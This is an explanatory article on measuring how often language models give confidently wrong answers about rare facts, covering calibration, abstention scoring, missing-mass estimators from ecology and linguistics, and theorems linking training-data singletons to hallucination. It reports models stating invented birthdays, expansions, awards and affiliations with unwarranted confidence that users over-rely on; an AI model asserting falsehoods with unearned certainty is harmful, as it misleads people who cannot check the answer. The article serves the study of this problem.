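# Estimating how often AI models are confidently wrong about rare facts

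## What a confident error on a rare fact is and why it is hard to count

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers to questions. Some of those answers are false, and researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it is plausible enough to pass for a true one. For questions with well-known answers, researchers routinely measure how often models hallucinate by writing a test, grading the answers and counting the hallucinations. Testing models on obscure facts is much harder, and these are also the facts models are most likely to get wrong.

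In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Someone who asked three times would have noticed that the dates disagreed, but someone who asked once would have seen no sign of an error. Newer models have the same problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, one of them an investment fund supposedly listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

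Anecdotes like these prove that such errors exist and leave their frequency open. Putting a number on it requires some definitions first.

### Confidence, abstention and calibration

Confidence here means the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is right. A tester can ask the model for a percentage, judge from the wording ("certainly" against "possibly"), or use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. These measures can disagree. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model stated an answer confidently while being unsure of it. A tester judging by the wording would have wrongly classed all of these answers as confident.

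One way round the problem is to let the model decline to answer, which is abstention, and to make the terms explicit. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

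which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that answers anyway is in effect betting that it is more than 75% likely to be right, whatever its wording.

A confident error can be defined as a wrong answer given with confidence above a stated threshold, or as any wrong answer given when the model was free to abstain. The second definition is looser because it sets no threshold, and the two can produce quite different counts for the same model.

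Confident errors are closely related to what Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call unknown unknowns, which are mistakes a predictive model makes with high confidence. They call mistakes made with low confidence known unknowns. In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. It learns to tell them apart by colour, so it labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. A human reviewer who checks low-confidence predictions would miss this error, so any method for finding such cases needs information from outside the model's own score.

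A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, and 800 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on the set as a whole, but it can still be badly calibrated on particular topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) makes this point with two topics, the capitals of US states and academic citations to theorems in functional analysis. If 900 of the questions were about capitals and 100 asked for citations, the model could reach the same total with 780 right answers about capitals and only 20 right citations. It would then be slightly underconfident about capitals (87% right) and far too confident about citations (20% right), so the 80% confidence would mislead a user who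 only wants citations.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. It doesn't guarantee calibration within groups that aren't listed. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example of a group. If medicine is on the list, scores are trustworthy on average across medical questions, but questions about common illnesses can still hide poor calibration on rare ones, just as state capitals hid citations.

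Language models can be confidently wrong about rare diseases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured the average gap between models' confidence and accuracy when they name a diagnosis. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the gap was 0.42 on the less rare diseases in the test and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Without a search tool, the models put the right disease first in at most 5% of the ultra-rare cases, so a gap of 0.73 must come from high confidence in wrong answers. The pattern seems to extend beyond medicine. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average in their preferred answer option, and on a set of tasks with graded difficulty, their overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder.

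### The quantity to estimate

Let μ be the question mix, meaning the probability distribution from which questions come. The quantity of interest is the probability that a question from this mix gets a confident wrong answer:

$$R_t(\mu)=\Pr_{q\sim\mu}\big[\text{confidence}(q)>t\ \text{ and the answer to } q \text{ is wrong}\big]=\sum_q \mu(q)\,e_t(q).$$

In the sum, μ(q) is how often question q comes up, which is not a property of the model, and e_t(q) is the chance that the model answers q wrongly with confidence above t.

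*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured something very close to this, the share of all responses in which a model was wrong but expressed strong certainty in its wording. GPT-4o's share was about 15% across languages, with 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Two Llama models had shares of 39% and 49%.

R_t is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains, so it can differ a good deal from the share of answers that are wrong. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. More than half of the answers it gave (26 out of 48) were therefore wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but it made almost three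 times as many confident errors, in the looser sense of wrong answers from a model free to abstain. A newer version can also abstain less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

Calibration would supply an upper bound on R_t for free. If a model is calibrated on the mix μ, then among its answers at any confidence level above t, fewer than 1−t are wrong, and so

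$$R_t(\mu)\le(1-t)\cdot\Pr_{q\sim\mu}\big[\text{confidence}(q)>t\big].$$

In the example of the capitals and citations, with t = 0.75, the bound is 25% and the true error rate is 20%. For the citations alone, the true error rate is 80%, far above the bound, because the model is not calibrated on that group. The guarantee covers only the mix of questions used to check calibration.

### Three question mixes

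At least three mixes matter, and one model has a different R_t on each. The training mix reflects how often facts appear in the training text. A benchmark mix reflects what its designers chose to include. The real-use mix is what people ask. Mathematical results about hallucination mostly concern the training mix. For instance, the theorems of Kalai and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and adds that error rates may be higher where it fails.

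OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how much the mix of questions can matter. On SimpleQA, the August version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 49%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, 11.6% of responses from gpt-5-main and 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking contained at least one major incorrect claim. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT models could search the web, and a ChatGPT response may contain many claims where a SimpleQA answer contains one. Neither measurement counts only errors above a stated confidence. Still, the 49% is not the chance of getting a false answer from ChatGPT, nor is the 11.6% the chance of getting one about an obscure vice president.

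A third kind of test uses real conversations, but not a representative sample of them. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its new model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are likely to be much higher than in ordinary use. The set also has a bias that the warning does not cover, because people can flag only the errors they notice. If nobody questions a wrong birthday for a little-known person, for example, that error never enters the set.

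### How facts that are each rare can add up

The common facts in a distribution form its head, and the many uncommon ones form its tail. A fact can be in the tail because it rarely appears in training text or because people rarely ask about it. These groups overlap, but millions of people may ask about last week's news when it is missing from the training text, and nobody may ask about a well-documented chemical constant for months. Most of the research concerns the tail of the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides this tail into rare languages and dialects, poorly represented cultures, specialist fields, and facts that are too new or too old to appear much on the web.

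Badhe and colleagues also describe the frequency of facts in web text as roughly Zipfian. Under Zipf's law, the fact at rank r in order of popularity has a probability proportional to 1/r, so the tenth most common fact comes up a tenth as often as the most common one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that users' questions follow this law exactly over a list of one million facts. The probabilities must sum to 1, which makes the probability of the fact at rank r

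$$\frac{1}{r\,H},\qquad H=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 14.39.$$

The fact at rank 10,000 then comes up about once in 144,000 questions. Each of the 990,000 facts ranked below it is rarer, but together they account for 32% of all questions.

If the model's confident error rate is 1% on the top 10,000 facts and 30% on the rest (the tail), the overall rate R_t is 0.68 × 0.01 + 0.32 × 0.30, or about 10.3%, and the tail contributes 93% of the errors. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. The same model would have a rate of 27.1% on a benchmark with 90% tail questions and 2.5% in a service whose users ask tail questions 5% of the time.

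The 32% figure depends heavily on the length of the list and on how fast popularity falls. With a billion facts on the list, the share beyond rank 10,000 rises to 54%. If popularity on the original list falls faster, in proportion to 1/r^1.5, the share drops below 1%. Whether the tail matters in total therefore depends on the shape of the actual popularity curve, which has to be measured, and a Zipf-like pattern in web text is only indirect evidence about what people ask.

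### Why nobody can simply count

The most direct way to count confident errors is to put a random sample of real questions to the model and check each answer. With the illustrative mix above, a sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 320 from the tail, enough for a decent estimate of the overall rate but not for any particular part of the tail. The fact at rank 10,000 has a 0.7% chance of appearing in the sample. A specialist topic that makes up one question in a thousand would appear about once, and a single right answer is almost no evidence that the model is reliable on that topic. Testers would have to draw about 100,000 random questions to get 100 on the topic. They can instead sample the topic directly, but only if they already suspect that the model makes confident errors there.

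Then someone has to establish the truth. Lakkaraju and colleagues account for this by allowing a fixed number of queries to an "oracle" that supplies the right label. For rare facts, the oracle may be one person. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known, asked a range of models for his biography and checked every claim by hand. Thirteen of the models listed made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten, with inventions that included awards and institutional affiliations. This is encouraging for the better models, but the test was one question about one person, and the biographies differed in length by a factor of eight, which gave some models many more chances to go wrong. Monperrus also tried language models as graders. The best one did well at spotting the errors, but only because it had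 a list of the false claims he had already found, so it could not have caught a new one.

People who write benchmarks also need an answer to grade each question against, so benchmark questions tend to favour facts that are easy to look up.

Ordinary users are poorly placed to catch these errors, since people mostly ask about things they do not already know. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports that people rely too much on confident answers, which makes them least likely to check a wrong answer when it is strongly worded. User complaints therefore undercount confident errors on rare facts.

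Because direct counting is so limited, researchers have mostly measured parts of the problem. One part is how much the training data missed. The Good–Turing estimator, a statistical tool for judging what a sample has left out, is relevant to this part. Another is how often the model answers when it should abstain. A third is how many of the resulting errors are caught by a detector, which is any method that flags answers as probably wrong.

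If 20% of questions concern facts missing from the training data, the model gives confident wrong answers to half of those, and a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers, then 4% of all questions (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40) get confident wrong answers that the detector misses. This estimate excludes errors on facts that the training data did contain. The multiplication is valid only if all three figures describe the same mix of questions, but in practice the first usually comes from training text and the other two from benchmarks.

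## How butterfly catches and Shakespeare's vocabulary gave estimates of the unseen

Estimating how much a body of training text leaves out is a version of a problem ecologists faced long before language models existed. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes how the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet returned to England in the early 1940s after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. The evidence was a list of how many times Corbet had caught each species, which left out any species he had never caught.

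*The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) lists how many butterfly species Corbet caught once, twice and so on. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. The list continues up to 24 catches and covers 501 species, and he caught another 119 species more than 24 times. The whole collection held 9,031 butterflies of 620 species, according to R Documentation's *corbet* page, which accompanies a copy of the data.

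An item that appears exactly once in a sample is called a singleton, and Corbet's 118 singletons are the main clue to what he missed. If he had caught every species dozens of times, he could have been fairly sure that few were left. Because he caught so many species only once, he had probably missed others. Statisticians have used singletons to estimate both the share of all butterflies that belong to uncaught species and the number of those species, though the share is much easier to estimate.

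### The share that a sample misses

The missing mass is the total probability of the items that have not appeared in a sample. For Corbet, it is the chance that the next butterfly he catches belongs to a species he has not yet caught. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, estimated it by the singleton rate, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of items that appear exactly once and n is the sample size. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, and the formula is now called the Good–Turing estimator.

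The derivation takes two steps. Suppose that every draw is independent and that species x has probability p_x. The chance that x appears exactly once in n draws is n·p_x(1−p_x)^(n−1), because its one appearance can come at any of n positions and the other n−1 draws must all miss it. Adding this up over all species gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}.$$

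After only n−1 draws, species x contributes p_x to the missing mass if every draw missed it, which happens with probability (1−p_x)^(n−1). The expected missing mass is therefore exactly the same sum, however many species there are and however common or rare each one is.

A butterfly's species is missing from the rest of the collection exactly when that butterfly is a singleton, so f₁/n is the share of butterflies that would have been new species if caught last. As an estimate for the full sample, f₁/n is slightly too high on average because the nth catch can only reduce the missing mass, but the excess is less than 1/n.

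An invented population, where the true missing mass is known, shows how well this works on a small sample. Suppose five common moth species each make up 12% of all moths and forty rare species each make up 1%. A catch of 20 moths might include 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 moths of the five common species, two moths of one rare species, and one moth from each of six other rare species. One common and six rare species are then singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 7/20, or 35%. The catch missed the other 33 rare species, so the true missing mass is 33%.

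Such a close match is partly luck. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives an approximate formula for the average squared error:

$$\text{MSE}\approx\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}f_2}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}f_1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where f₂ is the number of items seen exactly twice. With the moth counts (f₁ = 7 and f₂ = 3), the typical error is about 16 percentage points.

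Larger samples give much better estimates. David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved that, with high probability, the error is at most of order 1/√n (reported in Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). Skorski showed that the average squared error is at most about 0.608/n for any distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard way of turning an average squared error into a margin, the estimate is then within about 3.5/√n of the truth at least 95% of the time, which is 3.5 percentage points for 10,000 draws.

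The singleton rate plus or minus this margin gives upper and lower bounds on the missing mass. The margin is conservative, but it doesn't shrink when the missing mass is small. If the missing mass is only 0.1%, a margin of 3.5 percentage points is not much use.

For Corbet, the estimate is 118/9,031, or 1.3%, with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points by Skorski's formula. The chance that the next butterfly he saw would belong to a species he hadn't yet caught was probably lower, because his catch undercounts the common species. Fisher and colleagues note that once he had 24 specimens of a species, he no longer collected every one he saw.

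Singletons are not the only useful counts. Lee and Böhme derived an exact expression for the expected missing mass after all n draws:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_0]=\frac{\mathbb{E}f_1}{\binom n1}-\frac{\mathbb{E}f_2}{\binom n2}+\frac{\mathbb{E}f_3}{\binom n3}-\dots+(-1)^n\sum_x p_x^{\,n+1}.$$

The Good–Turing estimator is the first term. Only the last term involves the unknown probabilities directly, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the moth example. The expected missing mass therefore depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of species seen once, twice, three times and so on. Using the actual counts from the moth catch gives an estimate of 7/20 − 3/190 + 1/1,140 − 1/4,845, or 33.5%.

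In practice, one sample gives only noisy versions of the expected counts, and Lee and Böhme found that the full series varies too much to be useful, so they wrote a program that searches for a better combination of the counts. When there were at least as many draws as classes, it beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs. Its average squared error was about 80% as large, a fairly modest gain over a formula that needs only one division.

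### How many new species a longer search finds

Corbet had asked how many new species to expect, and in 1956 Good and George Toulmin published a formula for the number in a further t·n draws. Here t is the size of the new sample relative to the old one, not a confidence threshold.

Let λ be the number of times a species should appear in the first n draws on average. If its appearances are independent and come at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly i appearances is e^(−λ)λ^i/i!. The species counts as a new discovery if the first search misses it, with probability e^(−λ), and the second finds it, with probability 1−e^(−tλ). Multiplying these and writing the second as a power series gives

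$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-t\lambda})=t\,e^{-\lambda}\lambda-t^2\,e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!}+t^3\,e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!}-\dots$$

Apart from the powers of t, the terms on the right are the chances of seeing the species exactly once, twice and three times in the first search. Adding them up over all species therefore gives the expected values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, and putting in the observed counts gives the Good–Toulmin estimator:

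$$\hat U(t)=t f_1-t^2 f_2+t^3 f_3-\dots$$

For a single further draw this reduces to the Good–Turing estimator, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes.

Another two years in Malaya would double Corbet's sample, so t = 1 and the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … . Orlitsky and colleagues quote a version that stops at species caught 15 times and gives 75 new species. Extending the sum to species caught 24 times also gives 75. If the counts vary independently, the standard error is roughly the square root of 501, the number of species in the longer sum, or about 22.

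Fisher himself fitted the counts with a logarithmic series, in which the expected number of species caught i times is αx^i/i, with α about 135 and x = 0.997 for Corbet's data. On this model, doubling the sample adds about α·ln 2, or 94 species. That is within one standard error of 75, and much of the gap arises because the curve predicts 135 singletons where Corbet had 118.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proved that for samples up to twice the original size, no other estimator can cut the worst-case average squared error of Good and Toulmin's estimator by more than half. The paper also showed how to attach sound prediction intervals to their estimate.

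Beyond that range the formula quickly becomes unreliable. Suppose Corbet had planned four more years, so that t = 2. The term for species caught i times now has a factor of 2^i, which is almost 17 million for the three species caught 24 times. Stopping the sum at 15 catches gives 8,388 new species, and stopping at 24 gives minus 29 million. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the formula is still right on average in the Poisson model, but small random differences in the counts of common species now dominate the estimate.

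In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) addressed this problem by shrinking the later terms of the sum with a method called Euler's transformation. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this is the same as stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. Any fixed stopping point can leave a large error, but the error tends to switch sign from one point to the next, so averaging cancels much of it. They call the family of estimators that average in this way smoothed Good–Toulmin estimators.

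Their preferred version is easy to work out for Corbet at t = 2. The stopping point is distributed like the number of heads in five tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least one head is 31/32, the chance of at least two is 26/32, and so on. These chances become the weights of the terms:

$$\tfrac{31}{32}(236)-\tfrac{26}{32}(296)+\tfrac{16}{32}(352)-\tfrac{6}{32}(384)+\tfrac{1}{32}(928)\approx121.$$

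Using nine terms, Efron and Thisted's weights give an estimate of 153 new species, and Fisher's curve gives 149. The two smoothed estimates have standard errors of roughly 47 and 63, so Corbet's data are compatible with all three figures.

Even smoothed estimates become unreliable when t is large. Orlitsky and colleagues measured the error as a fraction of t·n, the largest possible number of new species, and proved that the average square of this fraction is at most of order n^(−1/t) for any distribution. With 10,000 draws and t = 2, n^(−1/t) is 0.01. At t = 9 it is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by always guessing half the maximum. They also proved that no other estimator can do fundamentally better, so reliable prediction is possible only up to t of order log n, a range that doubles when the number of draws rises from a million to a trillion.

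### The words Shakespeare did not use

Efron and Thisted applied these methods to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different; 14,376 of these appear once and 4,343 twice. The singleton rate is 1.6%, so about one word in 62 of a newly found text should be absent from the known works.

The same data show why a single appearance is a poor guide to how common something is. Good's general formula estimates the total probability of all items seen r times as (r+1)f_(r+1)/n. For the words Shakespeare used once, this comes to 2 × 4,343/884,647, shared among 14,376 words. On average, such a word should appear only 0.6 times in another text as long as the complete works.

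A second body of work of the same size would contain 11,430 new words by the Good–Toulmin estimate, with a standard error of 178. A model based on Fisher's approach gives 11,483. For ten times as much new text, Efron and Thisted's smoothed estimate is 45,188 and the Fisher model gives 57,704. The Fisher model fits the observed counts extremely well, but it implies that the number of new words grows without limit.

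To see how much they could learn from the data without such a model, Efron and Thisted looked for the smallest and largest numbers of new words consistent with the observed counts, allowing each count to be off by about one standard deviation.

| New text as a multiple of the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
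| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No upper bound |

The lower bound barely changes after t = 10, while the upper bound keeps growing. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he did not use. With a more cautious allowance of two standard deviations, the minimum falls to 30,845.

They also explained why there is no upper bound. Suppose Shakespeare knew a million more words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million bodies of work the size of the one we have. We would expect only about one of these words to appear in the known works, so the counts would look almost the same with or without them.

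A stronger assumption can fill the gap, namely that the tail of the distribution follows a power law. Under this assumption, Eriksson uses the share of observed species that were seen exactly once as the exponent. For Shakespeare the exponent is 14,376/31,534, or 0.456, which gives about 11,700 new words at t = 1 and 62,600 at t = 10. Both estimates fall within Efron and Thisted's bounds, but at t = 10 the bounds are so wide that the agreement only weakly supports the power law.

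### A simple lower bound on the number unseen

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a much simpler estimate of the number of unseen items, f₁²/(2f₂). It follows from the Poisson model used above. Writing f₀ for the number of unseen items, the expected counts are

$$\mathbb{E}f_0=\sum_x e^{-\lambda_x},\qquad \mathbb{E}f_1=\sum_x \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x},\qquad 2\,\mathbb{E}f_2=\sum_x \lambda_x^2e^{-\lambda_x}.$$

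The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}f_0\ \ge\ \frac{(\mathbb{E}f_1)^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}f_2}.$$

Chao's estimate equals the true number only when every item is equally common. When some items are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, so the estimate is a lower bound. This bound holds for the expected counts, so the estimate from a particular sample can still exceed the true number by chance.

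For Corbet's butterflies, the formula gives 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94 uncaught species. For Shakespeare, it gives about 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted's estimate is higher, at 35,000, because their method also uses the words that appear three or more times. For the moths, the formula gives about 8 missing species, but the actual number is 33.

Two populations can have similar missing mass but very different numbers of unseen species. Suppose a second moth population has the same five common species, but the remaining 40% is divided among 4,000 rare species instead of 40. Suppose also that a catch of 20 moths again includes eight rare ones, this time all of different species. Eight rare moths would all be of different species 47% of the time with 40 rare species and 99% of the time with 4,000, so the catch is weak evidence about which population it came from. If the common moths caught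 are the same as before, the Good–Turing estimate is 9/20, or 45%, for either population. The true missing mass is 32% with 40 rare species and 40% with 4,000, both within the error expected from 20 draws. The number of missing species is 32 in the first population and 3,992 in the second.

More data would separate these two populations, but there could always be another with even rarer species. Orlitsky and colleagues note that estimating the total number of items therefore requires an assumption about how rare the rarest can be. Estimating the missing mass doesn't require this assumption, because a species too rare to be caught adds almost nothing to the probability that the next catch is a new species.

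This makes the missing mass the more useful quantity for estimating confident errors. The rate R_t from the previous section weights each question by how often people ask it, so facts that nobody asks about contribute nothing to it, however many the model gets wrong.

### Why facts are harder to count than butterflies

Researchers have since applied these estimators to facts in training text, repeated answers from one model, and failures in software tests. The derivations all make three assumptions that are doubtful for facts: that draws are independent, that they come from a fixed distribution, and that the person counting can tell whether two items are the same.

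Facts come in groups. A page about a village mayor, for example, may give a birthplace, a party and a term of office. Eriksson allows for this dependence by treating each draw as a set of items. As long as the sets have a limited size, the Good–Toulmin estimator still works about as well as before for large samples. Eriksson's counterexample is a population whose animals all live in one cave, so an expedition finds all of them or none. A large online database is rather like this cave, because including it in the training text can add millions of facts at once.

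Copying is a worse problem. Eriksson mentions a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same fish, and such duplicates add no information. Websites often copy one another too. If a web crawler saved every page twice, no fact would appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, although just as many facts would be missing. Copying therefore makes the estimated missing mass too low, and an upper bound calculated from that estimate may fail. Removing exact duplicates helps, but rewritten press releases and encyclopedia entries are harder to find.

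Training text and users' questions also contain different mixes of facts, so a singleton rate of 1% in the text does not mean that 1% of questions concern missing facts. Efron and Thisted warned of a similar problem, that their predictions would fail if the newly discovered Shakespeare consisted entirely of business letters. The counts cannot correct for such differences, so one would have to sample real questions and check how many concern facts that the text contains.

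The estimate also depends on what counts as one fact. Even with words, the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Efron and Thisted treated "girl" and "girls" as different words, and merging them would have changed the number of singletons. With facts, a person's date and place of birth could be one item or two. Treating two phrasings of a fact as separate items, or counting a misprinted date that appears only once, can create false singletons and make the estimate too high. Confusing two people with the same name can hide real singletons and make it too low. A larger sample does not remove these errors.

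## Facts seen once in training as a lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts with the right probabilities must make false statements at no less than about the rate at which facts appear exactly once in its training data. A model whose training text lacks someone's birthday could avoid a false statement by declining to give the date, or by producing only birthdays that the text contains. Their proof explains why a model may do neither after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

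### The facts and assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule connects to other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman named Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Unless the training text reports this lunch, a model has no way to infer it. But a model can learn how to compare numbers from other examples, so it has no statistical reason to get facts such as 572 being smaller than 120,523 wrong.

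Lunches also illustrate how good prediction can produce falsehoods. A phone keyboard is helpful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses the same probabilities to write sentences about what particular people ate for lunch, most of those sentences will be false.

To keep the proof simple, Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data consist of n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that each document states at most one fact, and that none contains an error. The model then writes statements without being asked a question. Two more important assumptions are sparsity, which means that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and regularity, which means that the training data contain no information about which unseen statements are true. Under regularity, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability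 of appearing in future text.

The regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, fails even for facts about lunches. Once the training text includes what Alexa Wilkins ate on Tuesday, every other account of that lunch is false. Kalai and Vempala therefore also proved a version in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. This multiplies one of the error terms by r, so the bound remains useful when the facts have mild patterns but not when they have strong ones.

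The theorem also needs a different definition of calibration. Kalai and Vempala compare how often a model produces statements with how often those statements occur in real text, rather than comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. For example, all the statements that a calibrated model produces with a probability of one in a million each must also have an average probability of one in a million in real text. A perfect copy of the real distribution is calibrated in this sense, but so is a model that produces every possible statement equally often, so a calibrated model can still have learned very little.

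### Why missing facts become false statements

Let h be the share of the model's statements that are false, and sr the singleton rate of facts in the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with probability at least 1−ε,

$$h\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-M-\frac{3\rho}{\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

M is the miscalibration, which is zero for a calibrated model, and ρ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample of documents and is tiny for a large training set.

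Suppose that the missing mass, the total probability in real text of true statements absent from the training data, is 20%. The proof groups all possible statements by the probability that the model gives them. If the model is calibrated, each group has the same total probability in the model as in real text, so the groups that contain the missing facts must receive at least 20% of the model's probability. Some of the missing facts' share can go to seen statements in the same groups, but on average this is very little, because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones. The model therefore gives nearly 20% of its probability to unseen statements. By regularity it cannot concentrate this probability on the true ones, and by sparsity almost all of them are false, so false statements get nearly the whole 20%. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, so the last step replaces it with its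 Good–Turing estimate, the singleton rate.

No argument from calibration alone could give a much higher bound. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that picks a random unseen statement with probability sr and otherwise repeats a random fact from the training data. This program would be a terrible language model, but it satisfies all the assumptions and is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most a share sr of its statements are false.

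A model can predict text well and still make few false statements if it is not calibrated. In another of the paper's examples, a model outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Fewer than 1% of its outputs are false. Its prediction score, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to real text, worsens by at most log 100, or about 7 bits per document, which is small compared with the total score for a long document. The theorem does not apply to this model because it is badly miscalibrated.

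The bound can be calculated separately for each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunches. Even a research paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so the singleton rate for references should be low. The theorem therefore gives little reason for models to invent references, although they have often done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store much more than paper titles.

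The 2024 bound is weak for facts with only a few hundred possible answers. For birthdays, ρ is 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For the bound to hold with 99% probability, the term 3ρ/ε is 0.82, which makes the bound useless even at a singleton rate of 50%.

### Adding questions and abstention

The 2024 theorem does not include questions or the option for a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and used a different proof, which starts from the idea that producing a right answer is at least as hard as recognising one.

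They set up a classification task in which each example is a question with a response. Half of the examples are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong answers chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task if it accepts a response whenever it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers to the question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). Let err be the share of questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, and err_class the share of examples that it misclassifies. Then

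$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any question. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the training distribution produce responses above the threshold.

The factor of 2 arises for both kinds of misclassification. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the examples for its question, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. If the classifier rejects valid responses that make up 10% of the training distribution, these are 5% of the examples, since only half of the examples are valid. When δ is zero, the model also produces responses below the threshold 10% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each question has only |V| valid responses and each one below the threshold has a probability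 of at most 1/|E|. Almost the whole 10% must therefore be wrong answers, which is again about twice the 5% classification error.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ, because it minimises the average negative log probability that the model gives to the training text. If the model produced responses above the threshold too rarely, scaling up all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce this loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss as that factor changes, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. Anyone with samples of the training data and access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing the shares of training responses and of the model's own responses that are above the threshold.

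Direct evidence on calibration is more limited. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The plots measure calibration on four-option multiple-choice questions, which is fairly different from calibration on freely written answers.

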